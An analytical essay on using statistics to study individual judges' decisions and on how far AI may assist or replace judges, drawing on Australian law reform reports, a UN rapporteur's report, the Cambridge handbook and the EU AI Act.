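Such a gap would be much stronger evidence of a difference between the judges if cases were allocated at random. Between them, the judges heard 240 weak cases and 160 strong ones. If a computer had divided these at random, each judge would have received about 120 weak and 80 strong cases, and would have allowed about 44 of 200 (22 per cent). Luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 13 and 31 per cent less than once in 10,000 times. Anyone who found that gap after random allocation could be fairly sure that the judges were deciding differently. They would still not know which judge was right, or whether the cause was prejudice, a different view of the law or something else.

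### The refugee study and the case for publishing figures

Ghezelbash and colleagues tried to produce better figures than those in *ALA15*. They wrote a program to extract information from 6,756 published judgments in refugee cases that a federal court decided between January 2013 and March 2021. The judges were deciding whether a tribunal had made a serious legal error, not whether the applicant was a refugee. Overall, 7.68 per cent of applicants succeeded. Among the 30 judges who had decided at least 50 cases, the success rate ranged from 0.61 to 23.08 per cent.

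Legal representation explains part of the variation. Applicants with lawyers won 430 of 2,764 cases (about 16 per cent), while those without won 89 of 3,698 (about 2 per cent). But even among represented applicants, the success rate ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent, depending on the judge.

The study does not fully account for differences in case mix. The court said it allocated cases at random, but it did so within specialist panels, and judges who finished quickly received more cases. Senior judges also kept some discretion over allocation. The data also left out cases that the parties settled by consent, which may have included many of the strongest. The researchers say they used regression analysis, but the tests they describe mostly compare the outcome with one factor at a time. These tests do not show how much of the gap would remain after accounting for several factors together.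 The researchers say their figures do not prove what caused the differences.

They propose using the figures mainly to help judges improve. An unconscious bias is hard to detect in a single case, but a pattern over hundreds of cases may prompt a judge to look for one. They cite research suggesting that bias training does little, and recommend giving judges their own statistics and, preferably, a chance to discuss them with the chief justice or a panel of senior judges. They think publishing the statistics would work even better and would increase public trust. They cite Zalnieriute and Bell's 2021 chapter for the point that transparency is important to public confidence.

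Zalnieriute is more cautious about such figures, warning that even if they don't meet the legal test for bias, they may lead people to distrust judges. Lawyers might also use them to tailor arguments to particular judges, and each successful argument would then add to the data that led lawyers to choose it. She stresses that analytics can reveal patterns but cannot show how well someone judges.

In 2019, France banned the reuse of judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban followed a controversy over published figures on French judges in asylum cases. The judges said publication pressured them to move towards the average, which would interfere with their independence. Zalnieriute says the ban seems mainly to protect the judiciary, and she does not propose one for Australia. The law concerns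 judges' identities, so it does not prevent researchers from comparing whole courts.

The French judges' concern also applies to private feedback. A judge who has to explain an unusual success rate to the chief justice may feel pressure to change it, even if every decision was correct. In *Data and Judicial Impartiality*, Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and colleagues (2022) cite a review of 140 studies that found feedback can improve the work of healthcare professionals, but they acknowledge that there is little research on judges. They suggest testing private and public feedback in courts that decide many similar cases. They also argue for fully random allocation of cases within specialist panels, which would make the comparisons more reliable.

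Their best argument for publication is that outsiders will analyse judges anyway. When they released their data, the court objected that raw statistics needed context. A court that published its own figures could supply that context and include the cases missing from public databases. This would address much of Zalnieriute's concern about public confidence, but people could still misuse the numbers.

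### The Commission's final report

The Australian Law Reform Commission completed its final report, *Without Fear or Favour*, in December 2021. (Sharp later used the same phrase, which comes from the judicial oath, as the title of her lecture.) Three of its 14 recommendations dealt with data:

- The Attorney-General should publish annual statistics on the diversity of federal judges.
- The federal courts should collect information on whether court users think they received a fair process.
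- The federal courts should develop a policy on the statistical analysis of judicial decisions.

In the last of these, Recommendation 13, the Commission took a middle position. It thought statistics could help reveal bias and that courts should prepare for more outside analysis, but it did not recommend that courts publish figures on individual judges or intend to change the law on bias. It also warned about small samples, since a judge might appear to refuse bail to 80 per cent of defendants from racial minorities after deciding only five such cases.

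An example from the Menzies Research Centre's *Record keeping* illustrates the danger. The think tank, which supported Recommendation 13, singled out a judge who had ruled for trade unions in 10 of 11 cases, compared with 48 per cent for the court as a whole. If the judge's true rate were also 48 per cent, the chance of at least 10 wins in 11 cases would be about 1 in 250. The record is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the think tank picked this judge for having an extreme record, and at least one judge on a large court is more likely to have such a record by chance than any particular judge is.

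The Commission's discussion of data covered the use of AI to study judges, including the possibility of searching large numbers of judgments for signs of bias. It did not address software that advises judges how to decide, which was Zalnieriute's main concern. It cited a submission by Ghezelbash and others several times but not hers.

In September 2022, Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus accepted in principle all three recommendations that required government action, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission (2022). These covered diversity statistics, a new federal judicial commission and a more transparent process for appointing judges. The government's commitment did not cover Recommendation 13 because it was a matter for the courts.

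## How far judging may be automated

Zalnieriute's June 2021 submission ends with two points that suggest limits on automating judging. The first is that developers design most automated systems for administrative decisions, whereas judging requires discretion. The second is that directing a judge how to decide may compromise decisional independence.

The argument from discretion depends partly on what developers have built so far, so it would weaken if someone designed a system for courts. It also doesn't clearly separate courts from government offices. Immigration officials have discretion over some visas, while a judge has almost none when a company sues over an unpaid invoice and the customer never responds. The argument therefore supports limiting automation in some kinds of decision, such as sentencing or the care of a child, better than it supports limiting it in everything judges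 do.

The argument about direction also needs narrowing. It is strongest when whoever directs the judge has no power to make law. Parliaments regularly direct judges by listing factors they must consider or by fixing a minimum sentence, but they do so through general laws that anyone can read. A company that sets the threshold for a "high risk" label has no lawmaking power, even if the label influences the judge in much the same way.

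### Advice that judges seldom reject

Zalnieriute argues in her submission that merely relying on a secret tool is in tension with judicial independence. For other tools, her argument could be read narrowly, as ruling out only binding outputs. On that reading, a judge who may depart from the software's advice remains independent, even if the judge rarely does so. Zalnieriute does not say what should happen with an open tool whose advice judges could reject but seldom do.

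A better test of a judge's independence is whether the judge has formed a view of the case and how hard it is for the judge to disagree with the advice. How often judges reject the advice is a poor test, because they hardly ever reject a calculator's answer, and using one to add up damages does not make them less independent.

Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report as the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, passes on two warnings about what may happen when judges disagree with an AI system. The UN Secretary-General has warned that judges may face reprisals for departing from a system's recommendations. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, fears that judges may come to explain why they did not follow the system instead of why they decided as they did.

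A rule requiring judges to explain every departure from the advice, but not agreement with it, would encourage them to follow it, because disagreeing would always mean more work. Zalnieriute's argument against direction should cover such a rule, even though the advice would not be binding. *Loomis* avoids this particular problem because it requires judges to give independent reasons for every sentence, whether or not those reasons match the score.

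### The guide for judges

Zalnieriute co-wrote a guide to AI in courts for the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration, published in 2022 and revised in 2023. In the 2023 edition, Bell and colleagues explain the main techniques, from expert systems to machine learning, and survey how courts use AI and how its use by parties, lawyers and legislators affects courts. They end by considering how these tools affect six judicial values, from open justice to efficiency, but do not try to set a general limit on how far judging may be automated.

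Bell and colleagues also produced a web version that adds independence to the list of values and was last updated in November 2024. A 2026 update mainly revises the chapters on terms, tools and uses. It lists Bell, Bennett Moses, Legg and Vicki McNamara, but not Zalnieriute, as authors, so its new material is not evidence of her views.

Bennett Moses, explaining the guide in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), thinks it is better to give courts questions than rules. The guide's questions cover what problem the AI would solve, whether the court has authority to use it, how the court will test it, whom the court will consult, and whether the public will accept it. They also cover whether the setting is suitable, especially if the stakes are high, the people are vulnerable, the situation is new or emotions are strong.

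These questions can distinguish uses that fall at the same point on the scale of automation. A program that drafts orders for undisputed debts may leave the judge as much work as one that drafts decisions on where a child should live, but the second raises much more serious concerns about stakes and emotion. The weakness of this approach is that it attaches no consequence to a bad answer, so a court under pressure to clear its backlog can consider every question and then adopt the tool anyway.

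### From questions to a prohibition in Victoria

The Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, refers to the guide in its May 2024 guidelines for litigants, which also say that AI is not currently used to decide cases or prepare reasons. The Victorian Law Reform Commission took the judicial values in its consultation paper from the guide and used them to help develop eight principles for AI in courts and tribunals.

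The Commission's final report keeps those principles but adds a firm rule. In *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of that report, the Commission makes four recommendations:

- The Chief Justice should consider developing public guidelines for all the state's judicial officers, in consultation with the heads of the other courts. The president of the state's civil and administrative tribunal should release guidelines for its members based on them.
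- The guidelines should prohibit the use of AI for judicial decision-making.
- They should make clear that this does not prohibit supportive uses.
- They should encourage judges' support staff to discuss their use of AI with the judge.

Everyone the Commission consulted supported prohibiting AI decision-making, but the Supreme Court had no plans to issue guidelines to its own judges and expected to handle many of the issues case by case.

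Much depends on what counts as support. The Commission would let judges use AI to find cases, correct grammar, prepare chronologies and summaries, and help with complex research on a single issue. It advises caution when AI restructures or translates material. It thinks the prohibition may cover predictive analytics and AI assistants that comment on a judge's draft. A COMPAS score would therefore probably be prohibited even though it isn't binding, so the Commission goes further than the narrow reading of Zalnieriute's 2021 argument.

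Some of these boundaries look odd, because a summary that a judge reads before forming any view could shape the decision more than comments on a draft the judge has already reasoned through. The Commission did not want the guidelines themselves to list permitted uses, because such a list would soon be out of date. This would leave judges to decide much of what is allowed.

Courts elsewhere in Australia set different limits on judges' use of AI. New South Wales forbids judges to use generative AI even to proofread a judgment, while the High Court planned a pilot in 2025 to test closed AI programs for editing judgments.

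The Victorian Law Reform Commission also decided against requiring judges to disclose their use of supportive tools in each case, preferring a public inventory of the tools that courts provide. The Supreme Court opposed disclosure where AI supports the decision process, arguing that a judge's reasons stand on their own and an appeal can correct errors in them. That position is hard to reconcile with the stringent standard that Dancy and Zalnieriute propose for predictions of behaviour, since an appeal court cannot assess the influence of a prediction it does not know about.

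### The 2026 handbook

By 2026, Zalnieriute treated AI as already present in courts. *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Technologies in Courts* (Zalnieriute and Limantė, 2026) includes chapters on the theory of automated judging, its effect on judicial values, and practice in countries including Estonia and Nigeria. According to the chapter on Brazil, the country's judiciary has announced more than 100 AI initiatives.

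In their introduction and conclusion, the editors argue that courts will use AI and that the remaining question is how, and on whose terms. They describe its introduction as a "constitutional reckoning" that is more than a technical upgrade. They oppose both refusing to use AI and accepting it uncritically, and want to preserve the human and interpretive role of judging.

In 2021 Zalnieriute wrote that "some" believed technology would inevitably change judging, and she now says much the same herself. Her view of who should judge has changed less. In both periods she accepts some assistance from technology but resists handing the decision over to it, although she stressed discretion in 2021 and stresses interpretation in the 2026 conclusion.

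The new emphasis suits generative AI, which can offer a reading of a statute as well as a score. The Victorian Law Reform Commission mentions an American judge who used a large language model to interpret the ordinary meaning of a word, and a Dutch judge who used ChatGPT for information on electricity prices and the lifespan of solar panels. The American example is closer to the work Zalnieriute and Limantė want to protect. But protecting interpretation alone would not be enough, because a wrong figure for electricity prices could harm a party as much as a wrong definition.

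Saying that the question is "how" may also concede too much. It fairly describes courts in general, but any court can still refuse a particular tool. Satterthwaite allows for this by saying that judges should be able to consult others about which AI systems, "if any", to adopt.

### Support, replacement and supervision

The Australian legal scholar Tania Sourdin classifies court technology in another way. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, she distinguishes supportive technology, which informs and advises people, from replacement technology, which takes over work people used to do. She calls technology disruptive if it changes how judges work and makes very different forms of justice possible, as predictive analytics might. Her book *Judges, Technology and Artificial Intelligence* has a chapter on "Judge AI".

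Which of these categories a product falls into depends on how people use it. A summary of the evidence supports a judge who also reads the evidence, but it replaces that reading if the judge relies on the summary alone. In *Technology and Justice Intersections*, Sourdin accepts that more automation could make courts more effective, but she is also concerned about privacy, bias and fairness. She connects some of the ethical issues to the role of judges in a democracy.

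The handbook's chapter *AI and Judicial Accountability* challenges the idea that a judge's supervision is an adequate safeguard. It examines uses of AI from sorting cases to fully automated "smart courts", with examples from Europe, the Americas, Taiwan and China. It argues that AI weakens accountability at every level of automation, because it makes decisions less transparent, amplifies judges' cognitive biases and makes appeals harder.

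The claim about every level seems too broad. If software sends a case to the wrong list, a court can usually move it, so the error does much less damage than a flawed sentence. The doubt about supervision is more persuasive. Satterthwaite notes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer uncritically, may make human input ineffective.

A court could easily fail to notice that a judge is missing errors in drafts written by software. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 decisions and the judge changes 20 of them. If only those 20 were wrong, the judge caught every error. If 50 were wrong, at least 30 wrong decisions went out under the judge's name. The number of changes is the same in both cases. To find out how many errors were missed, the court could ask judges to decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the drafts, and then examine the cases where their decisions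 differed from the drafts.

### A right to a human judge

Satterthwaite derives a firmer limit from international law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. In her view, this right requires access to a human judge.

The covenant does not say so expressly, and a Special Rapporteur's interpretation does not bind states. "Access" could also mean that a human must decide every case, which would rule out an automated small-claims court. Or it could mean only that a full rehearing before a human judge must be available, in which case software could make the first decision. The second reading would protect people only if they knew they could ask for a rehearing and could afford to.

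Poor AI output is becoming a weaker reason for requiring judges to be human. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes Chief Justice Stephen Gageler of the High Court of Australia, who said a large language model trained on the law reports could produce "something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment". He expected its predictive power to come close to that of an individual judge within two years, if it had not already.

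Some of Bennett Moses's concerns about automating judging do not depend on the quality of the output. One is that judges may lose their skills if they rely on AI, even if it only writes drafts for them to edit. According to UNSW, she also argues from the rule of law that a judge should be someone who could, in principle, be in the dock themselves. An AI system is not subject to the law in the same sense, because sending it to jail would be meaningless.

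This is a good argument against replacing judges, because it would apply even if the software never made a mistake. It gives little reason to limit software that advises judges, since a judge who follows every recommendation is still subject to the law.

Bennett Moses also points to *Mabo*, in which the High Court of Australia rethought how the law applied to colonial settlement instead of following precedent. She fears that AI could keep the law from changing. That is a serious concern for a final court of appeal, but less so for routine claims, such as those over unpaid invoices, which rarely change the law.

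### Delay and the case for wider use

Keeping humans in charge has a drawback if people wait years for a decision. Robert Buckland (2025), a former UK justice secretary, argues for wide deployment of AI in his Harvard Kennedy School paper *The Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology*, on the grounds that it could improve access to justice and shorten cases.

Delay can itself violate rights, and a right to a human judge is worth much less to someone who cannot get a hearing. According to the handbook's chapter on the European Court of Human Rights, the violation the court finds most often is failure to provide a fair trial within a reasonable time. By its own standard, the court would be in breach in a sizeable share of its cases.

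But AI shortens the wait only if it speeds up whatever is delaying cases. A program that drafts judgments will not help much if the court lacks courtrooms or the parties cannot find lawyers. According to the handbook's chapter on efficiency, a case study of Brazil, people use "efficiency" in several competing senses, and the word can hide political choices because it sounds neutral. A court that closes cases faster may look efficient even if more of its decisions are wrong.

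Small claims are the most promising place for a compromise. The Victorian Law Reform Commission says courts might in future consider AI-assisted online dispute resolution for some matters, if developers sufficiently reduce problems such as inaccuracy, bias and opacity. It heard that such systems may work best for large numbers of simple disputes that involve little discretion. Zalnieriute's 2021 argument about discretion is also weakest for such disputes. Singapore is already testing generative AI in its Small Claims Tribunal for tasks such as translating documents, but not for deciding claims.

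### When to regulate, and the EU AI Act

Another handbook chapter, *Anticipatory Governance and AI in Courts*, is about when to regulate. It draws on the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who act early may restrict too much because they do not yet know what a technology will do, but if they wait, they may do too little, too late. The chapter also argues that legal duties alone are unlikely to give courts enough guidance. It recommends anticipatory governance, preparing for several possible futures and adjusting the rules as evidence arrives. A regularly updated guide fits this approach better than a fixed list of banned products.

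The chapter on Colombia gives a different reason to be sceptical of rules. It argues that judges will keep using AI tools as long as the tools answer legal questions, so regulation should focus on restrictions built into the software. Such restrictions could work better than a prohibition nobody can monitor, but they could also give suppliers more power over what judges can ask. This is close to the dependence on companies that worried Zalnieriute in 2021.

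The EU AI Act classifies AI as high risk if it helps a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. AI used only for ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments, is not high risk. The high-risk classification imposes extra legal duties but does not ban the use. According to the Act's preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but the preamble guides interpretation and does not create a separate duty.

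*From AI Ethics to AI Regulation* (2026), a chapter in a different Cambridge handbook, finds two views of AI in the Act. One treats AI as a tool that technical requirements can make safer, and the other as a technology that changes values and power relations throughout society. The first view dominates, according to the chapter, and the Act leaves judicial authorities considerable discretion over how to bring AI into their work. Courts that comply with the Act must therefore still decide how much of a judge's work to automate.

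The Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties for court tools were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were not ready.
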